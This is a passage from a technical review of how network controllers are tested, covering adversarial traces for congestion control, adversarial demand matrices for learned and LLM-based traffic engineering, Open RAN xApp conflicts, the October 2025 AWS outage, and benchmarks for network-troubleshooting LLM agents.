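| Canopy | 7.0 | 7.0 | its own adversary |
| Cubic | 7.7 | 18.8 | Vegas's adversary |
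| Orca | 10.1 | 12.1 | Illinois's adversary |
| LP | 10.2 | 29.6 | Canopy's adversary |
| Illinois | 15.1 | 18.4 | Vegas's adversary |
| Vegas | 16.7 | 16.7 | its own adversary |

Cubic is the clearest case. It lost 7.7 points on the trace its own adversary built and 18.8 on the trace built against Vegas. The delay constraint doesn't explain the difference, since Cubic's delay on the Vegas trace was 15.4 ms, above its baseline of 12.3 ms. Cubic's adversary could have produced the Vegas trace and earned a higher reward, but the trace it built caused less than half as much loss.

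All the losses, including those of the learned controllers, are therefore lower bounds. Canopy's 7 points is the largest loss found on six traces, and a better search might find a larger one. Some controllers may also be harder for an adversary to learn to attack, so a controller whose reactions are hard to predict could look robust while having weaknesses as bad as those of the others.

The ranking also depends on the column used. When each controller faces only the adversary trained against it, Cubic loses less than Orca, and Orca and LP lose almost the same amount. Learned and hand-written controllers separate clearly only after the transferred traces are added. Adding them is reasonable, because the damage a trace does to a controller counts regardless of which controller the trace was built against. However, four of the six traces were built against hand-written controllers and only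 two against learned ones, so the search may have had a better chance of finding weaknesses that hand-written designs share.

### Are learned controllers more robust?

Some of the evidence supports Chen and colleagues' conclusion. The learned controllers did better in both experiments, even when losses are calculated as a share of each controller's normal utilisation. A learned controller also had the highest utilisation on four of the six traces.

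On the other two traces, which had the longest queues, some classical controllers had higher utilisation and lower delay than both learned controllers. Cubic, Illinois and LP all did so on the trace built against Orca, and Illinois did so again on the trace built against Cubic. A ranking based on lost utilisation doesn't count the nearly fivefold increase in Orca's delay on the trace built against it. Delay was only a constraint for the adversary, so a test aimed at delay might well reverse the ranking.

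Canopy's loss of utilization is small partly because it started lower, using only 89.7% of the link on random traces. Illinois fell from 98.7% on random traces to 80.3% on its worst trace, only 2.5 points below Canopy's worst result, and had a slightly shorter queue. An operator who cares about the worst performance users get, rather than the size of the drop, would see little difference between the two.

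LP, which was designed to give way to other traffic, has the largest loss. Chen and colleagues examined a trace on which the bandwidth repeatedly climbs to a peak and then falls. LP sends slightly too much during each fall, so the queue grows a little with every cycle. After several cycles, its smoothed delay measurement crosses a threshold and LP cuts its window sharply, often just as bandwidth is becoming available. It then grows the window slowly until delay triggers another cut. The rule behind these cuts works as intended when other traffic is present but performs poorly on an empty link. Chen and colleagues say they don't mean the example as a criticism of LP. The largest losses of the other hand-written controllers range from 17 to 19 points.

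Ahmed and colleagues found nearly the opposite for LP, which was one of the hardest controllers to attack in their tests when only throughput counted. They varied latency as well as bandwidth and compared each controller with its rivals on the same trace. CCLab held the link's delay constant and compared each controller with its own results on random traces. A controller's robustness ranking can therefore move from near the top to the bottom depending on the test.

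Holding the delay constant may also have favoured some controllers. Chen and colleagues expect changes in delay to have less effect than changes in bandwidth, but leave the comparison to future work. AdvNet's results suggest otherwise, since changes in delay were critical to its most damaging traces. CCLab also tested the learned controllers only under fairly familiar conditions. The bandwidth range came from the trace collection used to develop Canopy, so the tests don't show how either learned controller would handle a 500 Mbps link.

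The tests also covered only two learned controllers, a small sample of a varied group. Canopy builds on Orca by adding formal verification to training, and the tests didn't include Aurora, which sets its rate with a neural network alone. The results support the narrower claim that when bandwidth changed within a familiar range, Orca and Canopy usually used more of the link than the four hand-written controllers did.

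### Why might the learned controllers have done better?

On the trace built against Canopy, Chen and colleagues found that the learned controllers changed the congestion window more from step to step than the hand-written ones did. The average change was about 6,500 for Orca and 7,100 for Canopy, but below 1,000 for each hand-written controller. The two learned controllers also had the highest values on a logarithmic version of the measure, which reduces the influence of very large windows. Chen and colleagues had first suspected that learned controllers adjust the window more smoothly, because a neural network can choose from a continuous range of actions.

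In plots of Orca and Cubic on the same trace, Orca's window rose and fell with the available bandwidth, while Cubic's followed it only loosely. According to the paper, learned controllers do better because they respond quickly, even if some of their adjustments are drastic.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from a trace where Orca did well. A controller can also respond quickly in the wrong way, so it would be more revealing to compare the two on the trace built against Orca, where Cubic had 10 points more utilisation and a shorter queue. If Orca's window still follows the bandwidth closely there, responsiveness can't be the whole explanation.

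Earlier evaluations were less favourable to learned controllers. Chen and colleagues summarise two that used fixed scenarios. Giacomoni and Parisis (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Congestion Control*, found that controllers trained by reinforcement learning quickly use available bandwidth but often share it unfairly and perform worse when conditions change. Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025), in *Learning-based vs Human-derived Congestion Control*, found that learned controllers were unstable and generalised poorly outside their training conditions.

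These findings don't necessarily contradict CCLab's, because its tests stayed within a familiar bandwidth range and didn't measure fairness. Fixed scenarios make it easy to compare controllers in the same situations and to test conditions that a search wasn't set up to explore. But they may miss a controller's weakness if it lies between the chosen scenarios.

### Video streaming

A video player also runs a control loop. It downloads a video in chunks of a few seconds each and chooses the quality of the next chunk based on recent download speeds and how much video it has already stored. Pensieve is a well-known controller that learned this task by reinforcement learning.

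Suppose the player has 10 seconds of video buffered, and the next chunk lasts 4 seconds. The connection has been running at 16 Mbps, so the player chooses an 8 Mbps version, which makes the chunk 32 Mb. If the bandwidth then drops to 2 Mbps, the download takes 16 seconds and the video freezes for 6 seconds. A 1 Mbps version would have arrived in 2 seconds. As with congestion control, the damage depends on what the controller did before the drop.

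Video streaming was among the first applications of adversarial search in networking. In *Robustifying network protocols with adversarial examples*, the workshop paper on which AdvNet builds, Gilad, Jay and colleagues (2019) demonstrated their reinforcement-learning adversary on video streaming and congestion control. They also used the conditions it generated to make learned controllers more robust.

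Later work has concentrated on congestion control. Ahmed and colleagues have built a prototype of AdvNet for video, but point out that such tests must also model chunk sizes and the player's behaviour. The Puffer project instead streams video to viewers over real networks with different controllers. It measures performance in conditions that occur in practice, but doesn't search for the worst ones, and a tester can't easily recreate the conditions that caused a particular failure.

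### Routing with traffic that the controller expected

Traffic engineering is a slower form of control. A company with data centres in many cities has to decide every few minutes how to divide the traffic between each pair of sites among the available paths. The input is a demand matrix, a table of how much traffic each site needs to send to every other site. A common goal is to minimise the load on the busiest link as a fraction of its capacity.

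*A Deep Learning Perspective on Network Routing* (Perry, Frujeri and colleagues, 2023) introduced DOTE, a neural network that reads recent demand matrices and directly outputs how to divide the traffic. More conventional systems first predict the demand and then calculate the best division for it. Perry and colleagues explain the difference with a small network, which is easier to follow with capacities in gigabits per second (Gbps).

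Sites A and B both send traffic to D. Each has a direct link to D and a second path through C, so the two second paths share the link from C to D. Every link can carry up to 60 Gbps. Half of the time A sends 100 Gbps and B sends 50, and the rest of the time the amounts are reversed. The best single prediction is the average, 75 Gbps each, and the best split for that prediction puts two thirds of each site's traffic on its direct link. But the site sending 100 Gbps then puts 67 Gbps on its 60 Gbps direct link. DOTE can learn to put 60% on the direct links instead. The busier site's direct link then carries 60 Gbps and the shared link carries 40 + 20 = 60, so no link exceeds its capacity.

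This solution is efficient on normal traffic because it relies on a pattern in the training data, where A and B are never busy at the same time. If both send 100 Gbps, DOTE's division puts 80 Gbps on the shared link, 33% more than it can carry. Some overload is unavoidable, because three 60 Gbps links can't carry 200 Gbps, but the best division would exceed each link's capacity by only 11%.

### How far the traffic has to shift

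Perry and colleagues tested DOTE on traffic from two research networks, Abilene and GEANT, and from Microsoft's private network. They trained it on the first 75% of the data, tested it on the rest, and compared it with an optimiser that was given the exact future demand. DOTE came close to the optimiser's performance and stayed within a few per cent of it on average for four weeks without retraining. They also disabled up to 20 randomly chosen links on Microsoft's network, and DOTE still outperformed a prediction-based system that was given the list of failing links in advance.

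One test simulated unexpected traffic by multiplying every demand by a random factor. On GEANT, the load on the busiest link rose to 2% above the reference when the factors were within 10% of 1, 2.9% when they were within 25%, and 3.8% when they were within 35%.

Those small losses are less reassuring than they look, because the random factors were independent, and independent errors partly cancel. If 25 equal demands share a link and each varies by up to 35%, the typical error in a single demand is about 20%, but the typical error in their total is 4%. A real surge can affect many demands at once. Perry and colleagues report that customer traffic between two of Microsoft's sites can exceed 100 times its average for long periods. Their tests on recorded data may include some of these surges, but the random factors don't resemble them.

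Independent errors are a better model of measurement noise. In *Stable and Fault-Tolerant Decentralized Traffic Engineering*, Devraj, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2025) compared demand matrices that separate controllers had calculated for the same cloud network in the same period. The figures differed by more than 10% for a quarter of site pairs. Devraj and colleagues also think poor generalisation is one reason operators have deployed few deep-learning systems for traffic engineering.

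Adversarial tests have found much larger performance losses than random ones. *End-to-End Performance Analysis of Learning-enabled Systems*, by Namyar, Schapira and colleagues, describes a search tool that needs a precise model of only some of a system's components. They report that a leading learned traffic-engineering system can perform six times worse than the optimum, a much larger gap than its developers had found.

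### A language model that divides traffic

The most detailed adversarial results for routing concern LMTE, which uses a language model to divide traffic among paths. A small trained network converts recent demand and the link layout into a form the language model can process, and a final step converts the output into the share of traffic for each path. Alizadeh, Namyar and colleagues (2026), in *Blackbox Performance Analysis of LLM-based Network Control*, trained LMTE on 20,000 artificial demand matrices for a network called B4 until its accuracy on similar, unseen matrices exceeded 99.5%.

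They then tested it with LENS, a tool that learns by reinforcement learning how to edit a demand matrix so that LMTE carries less traffic than an optimal solver. Early edits usually find the rough shape of a damaging matrix, but later ones often undo what the earlier ones achieved. LENS therefore works in stages. After each stage, it replaces one demand at a time with several alternative values and measures the average effect:

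$$\text{importance}_i = R(I) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} R_{i,j},$$

where $R(I)$ is the current gap and $R_{i,j}$ is the gap after replacing demand $i$ with its $j$-th alternative. If the gap is 40 and falls to an average of 15 when a demand changes, that demand has an importance of 25, and LENS freezes it. If the average stays at 40 or rises, LENS leaves the demand free for the next stage. Without these stages, ordinary reinforcement learning found gaps a third to a fifth as large.

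With no limits on the traffic, LENS found a matrix for which LMTE carried less than the optimal solver by 57.5% of the network's total link capacity. Since the optimum can't exceed that capacity, LMTE carried less than half of what was possible. Alizadeh and colleagues then capped each demand at the largest single demand in the training data, and the total at the largest total. The gap fell to about 15%, still far more than the accuracy figure would suggest.

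Even the limited matrices may differ greatly from the training data. The training matrices came from a gravity model, which makes the traffic between two sites roughly proportional to the product of their sizes, so large sites send a lot to each other. The two limits would also allow a matrix in which a few small sites exchange huge amounts of traffic and the large sites send almost nothing. Whether such a pattern matters depends on the operator's network. LENS can enforce further restrictions, such as a maximum distance between sites that exchange traffic, but the published LMTE result uses only the two limits.

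Under the same limits, LENS found a gap 180% larger than the best result from random search, hill climbing or simulated annealing, which was about 5.5%. LENS also found larger gaps than these methods in Teal, a traffic-engineering system trained by reinforcement learning, and in a hand-written rule that sends small demands along the shortest path, so weaknesses of this kind are not specific to language models.

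These routing tests leave out part of the control loop, the effect of a routing decision on later traffic. In DOTE's tests, demand stays fixed within each interval and doesn't depend on the chosen paths, and LENS scores one decision for one matrix. On a real network, congestion makes many senders slow down, so a bad decision can reduce the traffic that the controller measures next. The controller may then underestimate demand and leave too little capacity for the senders when they try to speed up again.

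## How are controllers tested when several share a network?

Most of the tests described so far examine one controller at a time. A mobile network built on Open RAN may run many controllers written by different companies, and each one changes the conditions that the others measure. Two controllers that pass every test separately can therefore still fail when they run on the same network.

### One cell and two applications

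Engineers measure radio power in dBm, a logarithmic scale on which adding 3 roughly doubles the power. Suppose a cell transmits at 40 dBm (10 W) and the weakest signal received by any of its phones is −98 dBm. That signal rises or falls by about 1 dB for each 1 dB change in the cell's power. An energy-saving xApp lowers the power by 3 dB whenever the cell is quiet, down to a floor of 34 dBm. A coverage xApp raises the power by 3 dB whenever the weakest signal is below −100 dBm.

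Each application works when it runs alone. The energy-saving application cuts the power by three quarters, from 40 to 34 dBm, in two steps. The coverage application raises the power from 34 to 40 dBm and stops once the phone's received signal is back at −98 dBm.

When both applications run on a quiet cell at 40 dBm, the energy-saving one cuts the power to 37 dBm. This leaves the phone's signal at −101 dBm, and from then on both applications request power changes. If they act in the same cycle, their requests cancel, so the power stays at 37 dBm, the phone stays 1 dB short, and the energy saving stops halfway. If they act half a cycle apart, the power swings between 37 and 40 dBm while the cell is quiet, and phones near the edge may move back and forth between cells.

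This is a real failure, because a constant 38 dBm would have kept the phone at −100 and still saved more than a third of the power. Its form depends on timing, which neither application controls.

### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts

Two applications are in direct conflict when they try to control the same parameter. They are in indirect conflict when they change different parameters that affect the same performance measure. For example, one application might adjust the signal margin at which a phone moves to another cell, while another tilts the antennas to balance the load. Both changes shift the boundary between cells, so each can undo the other's work. An implicit conflict involves a link that nobody has recorded, as when a power change harms a measure thought to depend only on other settings.

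These definitions follow *xApp-Level Conflict Mitigation in O-RAN, a Mobility Driven Energy Saving Case* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2024). A tester can find possible direct conflicts by comparing the lists of parameters that each application controls. To find indirect ones, the tester also needs a map of which parameters affect which measures. Implicit conflicts appear only while the network is running. Once an engineer adds the missing link to the map, an implicit conflict counts as indirect. Wadud and colleagues complain that some other papers use "implicit" for what the O-RAN Alliance, the industry body behind the specifications, calls indirect, so counts of each type may not be comparable across papers.

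Their own detector waits until a performance measure falls below its threshold, then looks up which parameter changed recently and which applications it affects. It took 0.4 to 0.5 ms per conflict and classified every case correctly. But the test used an invented model of five applications and supplied the parameter lists in advance, so the perfect score mainly confirms that the program follows its rules. Under one of those rules, the detector labels any drop it can't explain from the lists as an implicit conflict, which on a real network could include a drop caused by a sudden crowd.

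### Sandboxes, simulators and twins

PACIFISTA checks for conflicts before an operator releases an application. According to *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues, 2026), it profiles applications in a sandbox, a closed environment without real users. It then uses a statistical distance to calculate how severely they conflict, and blocks combinations that exceed a threshold. One common distance is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If the weakest phone's signal is below −100 dBm in 10% of readings under the coverage application and in 45% under the energy-saving one, the gap at that value is 0.35.

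Profiling applications one at a time limits the work, since 20 applications need only 20 profiles. But neither profile in the earlier example would show the power swings, because they occur only when both applications run at the same time.

The cheapest way to run applications together is in a simulator. The US standards institute NIST publishes ns3-oran, which adds a model of the Open RAN controller to ns-3, the simulator that CC-Fuzz used. A similar tool, ns-O-RAN, connects simulated base stations to a real controller, so testers can run the actual xApp code. The Colosseum test bed adds real radio hardware. Its base stations run complete mobile-network software, and it imitates the radio paths between the transmitters, so testers can repeat the same radio conditions in every run.

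Simulators and test beds like these usually test the fast loop of the xApps. Many functions also need the slow loop, in which an rApp sets a policy and an xApp carries it out. *ONDT* (Catalan-Cid, Aleixendri and colleagues, 2026) describes a digital twin that runs both loops. A digital twin is a virtual copy of a network on which engineers try out changes, though it may not predict the live network accurately. ONDT uses commercial controllers from Juniper and a Keysight emulator in place of the base stations.

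In the published test, the emulator reproduced 72 hours of traffic at three sites, based on an operator's data, with peaks of 1,000 active phones and 4 Gbps. An rApp used a trained model to decide when each site could run without its extra-capacity cell. It sent this policy to an xApp, which switched the cells off and on. Average energy use fell by about 35%, while the share of throughput readings below target rose by 3 to 4 percentage points. To keep cells from switching too often, the rApp acted only after its measurements had been stable for a while.

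The two applications were designed to cooperate, so the test shows that ONDT can run the whole chain but doesn't show whether it can find conflicts. Catalan-Cid and colleagues also had to disregard some sharp dips in throughput that the emulator itself caused whenever the number of phones changed. An automated search for low throughput would probably have converged quickly on those dips.

### Is every conflict worth stopping?

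Blocking or changing an application's request costs computing time and signalling, and some conflicts end by themselves. In *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026), Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz propose a program that chooses between tolerating a conflict, deferring the decision and intervening. It first estimates the loss from doing nothing:

$$L = s\,\delta\,(1 + 0.35\rho + 0.25\omega + 0.40\kappa + 0.25\lambda)(1 + 0.18\,r_h - 0.12\,r_b).$$

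Here $s$ is a severity score for the pair of applications, calculated in the style of PACIFISTA, and $\delta$ is the observed drop in performance. The first bracket adds weight for how long the drop has lasted ($\rho$), how many cells it affects ($\omega$), how much the operator cares about the measure ($\kappa$) and how busy the system is ($\lambda$). The second counts earlier conflicts that did harm ($r_h$) or resolved themselves ($r_b$). The net benefit of intervening is

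$$U = \eta L - \xi u - C,$$

where $\eta$ is the share of the loss that the remedy should remove, $\xi u$ is a penalty for uncertainty and $C$ is the cost. The program tolerates the conflict if $U$ is below −0.02 and intervenes if it is above 0.18 and the uncertainty $u$ is no more than 0.70. Otherwise it defers, at most twice, and then intervenes anyway.

With $s = 0.24$ (close to the highest severity in the study), $\delta = 0.5$ and a first bracket of 2, the loss is 0.24. If $\eta = 0.88$, the uncertainty penalty is 0.02 and the cost is 0.06, the net benefit is 0.13, so the program defers. If the same pair has already caused harm twice, the loss rises to 0.33 and the net benefit to 0.21, so the program intervenes.

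The researchers tested the program in 30 simulated runs, each with nine radio units and 100 moving users. Four xApps managed handovers, load, coverage and energy, and the handover xApp used a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Any two xApps could conflict. Runs averaged 118.3 conflict episodes. The program deferred 66.8% of them, intervened to mitigate 19.8% and tolerated 13.4%.

These percentages describe the decision rule, not its effect on the network. The simulation never carried out the decisions and scored them with the same formula that had produced them, so the study contains no measurements of throughput or energy after an intervention. The program made 47.6% of the interventions only because it had run out of deferrals, and their average net benefit was 0.04, compared with 0.21 for the rest.

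The main claim is that the program gained 3.9 times as much per intervention as a policy of always intervening. But always intervening gained more per conflict episode (0.034 versus 0.027), and a simple rule of intervening whenever $U$ is positive gained 0.047. Since $U$ already subtracts the cost of intervening, the more selective program is better only if interventions have costs that the formula leaves out.

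### Letting the decisions take effect

The same researchers then ran a closed-loop test, in which each decision changed the simulated network that the applications measured next. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026), by Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, uses ns3-oran to simulate 13 base stations and 117 phones. Four applications, called xApps, act every half second, but the study examines only the conflict between coverage and energy saving.

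The new program predicts the weakest phone's signal by adding both power requests to the current reading. In ten calibration runs, 95% of such predictions were within 3.36 dB of the true value. The program therefore tolerates a conflict if the prediction is at least 3.36 dB above the required −95 dBm, intervenes if it is more than 3.36 dB below, and defers in between. Suppose one application asks for +1 dB and the other for −1 dB, with the phone at −92.5 dBm. The requests cancel, the prediction is −92.5, and the program defers. If the conflict is still unresolved after two deferrals, the program allows as much of the power cut as it can while keeping the pessimistic prediction at −95:

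$$-92.5 + 1 - 3.36 + 95 = 0.14\ \text{dB}.$$

The comparison covered 20 further runs. Under fixed priority, the coverage application always won.

| Policy | Throughput (Mbps) | Radio energy (J) | Decisions made with the signal below −95 dBm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 68.4 | 4,513 | 92.8% |
| Fixed priority | 76.8 | 4,426 | 78.5% |
| Confidence-aware program | 80.2 | 4,396 | 58.2% |

Leaving the conflict alone was the worst policy on every measure, which is good evidence that the interaction does harm in this simulation. The results don't show how much harm it does, because no run had only one of the two applications active. The high percentages in the last column partly reflect when the simulation takes the reading, since the coverage application requests more power only when the signal is already weak.

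The paper reports 30% fewer interventions than fixed priority, based on one run in which the program intervened in 280 of 400 conflicts and deferred another 101. During a deferral, however, the program lets the power increase through and holds back the cut, so the network doesn't receive what the applications requested. If deferrals count as interventions, the total is 381 of 400, a reduction of less than 5%.

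### Who decides which application was right?

A test of conflicting goals also needs an oracle that weighs them. Almohammedi and colleagues simulated seven cells in which an energy-saving xApp requests 10 dBm and a throughput xApp requests 46 dBm, or about 40 W. They scored each compromise as total throughput minus $w$ times the power in watts, where the operator chooses $w$. The best setting was about 29 dBm at $w = 0.1$, about 23 dBm at $w = 1$, and the energy-saving xApp's 10 dBm at $w = 5$.

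Increasing power didn't reliably increase throughput, because it also caused more interference with the six neighbouring cells. Total throughput was steady at low power, fell between about 35 and 39 dBm, and partly recovered towards 46 dBm. A compromise in that range carried less data than the setting either application would have chosen, so compromising isn't automatically safe.

The ranking of methods also depended on the oracle. Almohammedi and colleagues' proposed method came closest to the optimum on the weighted score, ahead of always obeying the energy-saving application. But when they counted how many of two fixed targets each method met, one for throughput and one for power, always obeying that application scored 100% and their method scored 74%.

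These results come from limited half-second simulations of each power level, with phones near the edges of their cells and constant heavy traffic. The researchers looked up the stored results during the 40-step tests, so a decision couldn't change the traffic or the phones' positions later in a test.

### When the measurements are wrong

Applications on the same controller can read measurements from a shared database, so a wrong entry may mislead several of them, but the published tests examine one application at a time. Chiejina, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN*, used real radios to connect a phone to a base station and switched on interference halfway through each three-minute run. An xApp had to recognise the interference so that the base station could adapt its transmissions.

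One version of the xApp examined images of the radio spectrum and was right 98% of the time, while another read ordinary performance measurements and was right 97.9%. Deliberately distorting the inputs cut their accuracy to 0% and 3.7%, respectively. Throughput dropped and more blocks of data arrived with errors, though the paper shows these effects only as curves. Retraining the models to resist distortion raised accuracy to 96% and 98.3% and brought throughput close to normal.

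*Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) tested a slower control loop, a power-saving rApp on an emulated network. Distorted measurements of cell load led the rApp to switch off two of six capacity cells at the busiest time. Users of those cells moved to the overlapping coverage cells, which slowed down, and total throughput fell sharply. In the same study, retraining made models harder to mislead but didn't remove the weakness.

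Both studies used distortions chosen to do harm, so they measure worst-case sensitivity. An ordinary sensor fault would probably do less damage. But neither test includes the reactions of other applications. If a power-saving rApp wrongly switches off two cells, a load-balancing xApp will start moving phones to other cells and a coverage xApp may raise the power, each responding correctly to a problem that another controller created.

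### How fast the combinations grow

Among $n$ applications there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs and $2^n - n - 1$ groups of two or more.

| Applications | Pairs | Groups of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 11 |
| 9 | 36 | 502 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,555 |

Nine controllers is a realistic number for one network. *Intelligence as a Founding Principle* (Chih-Lin I, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists nine radio-management functions that rApps and xApps can perform, including handovers, load balancing and energy saving. If an operator could buy each from any of three suppliers, there would be $3^9 = 19{,}683$ possible combinations.

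If each combination gets 20 ten-minute runs, one after another, testing all pairs of 20 applications would take 26 days, and testing all possible groups would take about 400 years. Updating one application would mean retesting 19 pairs, and adding a 21st would mean testing 20 new ones.

Running all 20 applications at once covers every pair in a single test, but one application may hide a conflict between two others, and the tester can't tell from a failure which pair caused it. A tester can also skip pairs whose parameters have no known effect in common. This works for direct and indirect conflicts but can miss implicit ones, which by definition arise from unknown effects.

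Even a complete list of groups doesn't account for timing. The two power applications produced either a constant weak signal or an endless swing, depending on when each one acted. In the interference tests, a full control cycle took 56 ms for the xApp that read performance measurements and 546 ms for the one that read spectrum images. Replacing one version with the other could therefore change how the xApp interacts with other controllers.

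### The AWS outage of October 2025

A timing problem caused a large real-world failure on the night of 19 October 2025, when DynamoDB, a database service on which much of the Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud depends, became unreachable in the company's Northern Virginia region. AWS described the failure in *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2025). It began with conventional automation that maintains records in DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. No learned controller was involved.

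One program, the planner, regularly writes plans that list which addresses should serve each name. Three copies of a second program, the enactor, work independently to put these plans into effect, so that the service can survive the loss of one. According to AWS, two of them then raced:

1. An enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force and began to apply it, but ran into unusually long delays.
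2. Meanwhile the planner produced many newer plans. Another enactor applied one of these and started a clean-up to delete plans that were far out of date.
3. The delayed enactor reached DynamoDB's main name and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its earlier check was no longer valid.
4. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in force. Every address for the name disappeared, and the system could not repair itself until engineers stepped in.

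Each action followed a sensible rule, so a test of one enactor or of the clean-up alone would probably have passed. Most tests of two enactors at normal speed would probably have passed too. To expose the fault, a test has to pause one enactor between its check and its update long enough for the other to finish and clean up.

A fuzzer could do this if its inputs included delays. Suppose an enactor takes 100 steps, and the fault appears only after a long enough pause at one particular step. If the fuzzer pauses the enactor at one random step per run, and a tenth of the pauses are long enough, one run in 1,000 would trigger the fault, and 3,000 runs would have a 95% chance of finding it. These numbers are invented, but the search would probably have been practical for an engineer who thought to test delays. An engineer might also have found the fault by reading the enactor's rules, which isn't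 possible with a learned policy.

DynamoDB recovered in under three hours, but other automation kept failing into the next afternoon. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them and tried to reconnect to them all at once. This took so long that requests timed out and rejoined the queue, until engineers limited the incoming load and restarted parts of the system. Later, automatic health checks began testing new servers before their network settings had arrived. The checks alternated between failing and passing, so load balancers kept removing working capacity and putting it back, much as the two xApps kept changing the cell's power. AWS said it would add tests of the server manager's recovery process to its existing large-scale tests.

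## How are language-model agents that run networks tested?

A language-model agent runs a network through text commands. It receives a request, such as a report that two offices can't reach each other, sends a command to a device, reads the reply and chooses the next command. It stops when it reports that the job is done or reaches a limit on turns. LMTE, the language model that divided traffic among paths, isn't an agent in this sense because it makes only one decision for each demand matrix.

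A congestion controller can only change a window or a rate, but an agent can send any command that its tools accept, including one that erases a working configuration. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same agent may repair a fault on one run and fail on the next, perhaps after many more turns. A single run is therefore little evidence of how reliable the agent is. Repeating runs is slow. If each takes 30 minutes, one emulator completes 48 a day, far fewer than AdvNet performs in a single search.

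### What a test has to vary

Testers vary the network's layout and the fault, as they would for other controllers. They also need to vary the wording of the request, which may be vague or wrong. *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 troubleshooting scenarios on eight emulated networks. In 80 scenarios, the user's report, or ticket, accurately describes a real fault. In 72, the ticket describes a fault but the network is healthy. The other 48 tickets concern a real fault but name the wrong device or cause.

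The researchers also rewrote each of the 72 false reports in five styles, such as vague and unsure or confident and mistaken, while leaving the network unchanged. This is a metamorphic test because the correct diagnosis, that nothing is wrong, stays the same. The wording changed accuracy by up to 14.5 percentage points. The writer's confidence mattered less than how much checkable detail the report gave, such as addresses and device names. The three agents handled tickets that blamed the wrong device or cause well, but they diagnosed faults in up to 24% of healthy networks.

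Tseng and colleagues criticize the NIKA benchmark because it always contains a fault and so can't reveal this weakness. *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* (Jiang, 2025) describes NIKA, which replays hundreds of incidents covering 54 kinds of problem. Larger models detected the problems more often but still struggled to locate them.

Telemetry, the measurements a network reports about itself, can also be wrong. The survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing agents with missing, delayed or contradictory telemetry. An agent without enough evidence should stop or ask for help. The survey proposes scoring this as the share of cases with too little evidence in which the agent stops, minus the share of cases with enough evidence in which it stops, so an agent that always stops scores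 zero. In the survey's invented example, the agent stops in 42 of 50 incidents with missing data and 6 of 50 with complete data, which gives 42/50 − 6/50 = 0.72.

### Generating tasks and scoring them

*NetArena* (Zhou, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) generates new tasks on demand, so a model can't have memorised the answers. It describes a network as a set of states, with actions that turn one state into another. For a planning task, it picks a starting state and applies random actions, and the agent must produce the same result. For a repair task, it applies hidden faulty commands to a healthy network, and the agent must undo the damage. Any repair that works counts as correct.

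The routing tasks use one emulated router that connects two to four groups of computers. The program chooses among five categories of fault, such as a disabled interface or a wrong route, and can cause each in several ways. Harder tasks combine two faults. Other NetArena tasks involve planning capacity for a model data centre with 5,493 components and repairing access rules between 11 online services.

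Zhou and colleagues score correctness from the final state alone. Safety depends on every state along the way. If $s_t$ is the state after action $t$, and $C$ is the set of constraints, then

$$\text{safe} = 1 \text{ if } s_t \text{ satisfies } C \text{ for all } t = 1, \dots, T, \text{ and } 0 \text{ if not.}$$

Latency is the number of turns in repair tasks and the running time of the agent's code in planning tasks.

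The routing tasks apply these definitions loosely. An agent loses safety marks for any configuration change that fails to fix the problem, so a low score may reflect useless commands as well as harmful ones. The correctness check tests only whether all the computers can reach each other, but one of the injected faults delays traffic without blocking it. If the delay is short enough, the network would pass the check before the agent did anything.

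The five agents tested used GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, models from 2024. The paper gives average correctness as 24% in one place and 44% in another, and puts even the best agent below 60%. These figures say little about current agents, but the results on sample size are still useful. For a success rate $p$ over $N$ tasks, the 95% confidence interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}.$$

At a success rate of 40%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way for 150 tasks and 2 points for 2,000. Two agents looked about equally safe on 150 of the access-rule tasks, but on 2,000 one was noticeably less safe.

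### What can a benchmark guarantee?

*NetAgentBench* (Twabi, Ding and Kondo, April 2026) models the test as three finite-state machines, each a set of states and the moves between them. One builds the network, another represents it while the agent works on it, and the third, a controller, runs the test from set-up to scoring. When the agent sends a configuration command, the network moves from a stable state to a pending one while the routers exchange messages and update their routes. It then settles into a new stable state, or enters an error state if the routers take too long.

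Twabi and colleagues prove that the same commands on the same task always earn the same score, and that the benchmark accepts a configuration if and only if the final state meets every requirement. They also prove that every test ends, because tests are limited to 100 turns and 30 minutes. The proofs about scoring assume that each command has only one possible outcome and that diagnostic commands reveal everything the requirements refer to. In a real emulator, message timing varies, so a network that usually settles just within the time limit may sometimes miss it. They attribute all variation in scores to the agents, which is correct only if the emulator fits the assumptions.

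The overall score is the average of three parts: the share of requirements met at the end, whether the configuration still works after its commands run a second time, and the share of commands that were valid. The repeat test matters because automated systems often reapply configurations. However, it checks the network only after the network has settled again, so it would miss a connection that dropped briefly before then.

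The benchmark has five tasks, and each model made 75 runs.

| Model | Average score | Runs that met every requirement | Average turns | Runs with a "meltdown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.508 | 24.0% | 12.4 | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30b | 0.310 | 12.0% | 12.8 | 29.3% |
| Llama-3.3 | 0.231 | 6.7% | 3.6 | 21.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0.221 | 5.3% | 6.3 | 24.0% |

Three of the four models averaged less than 0.33, the score the published formula would give an agent that sent one valid diagnostic command and stopped without configuring anything.

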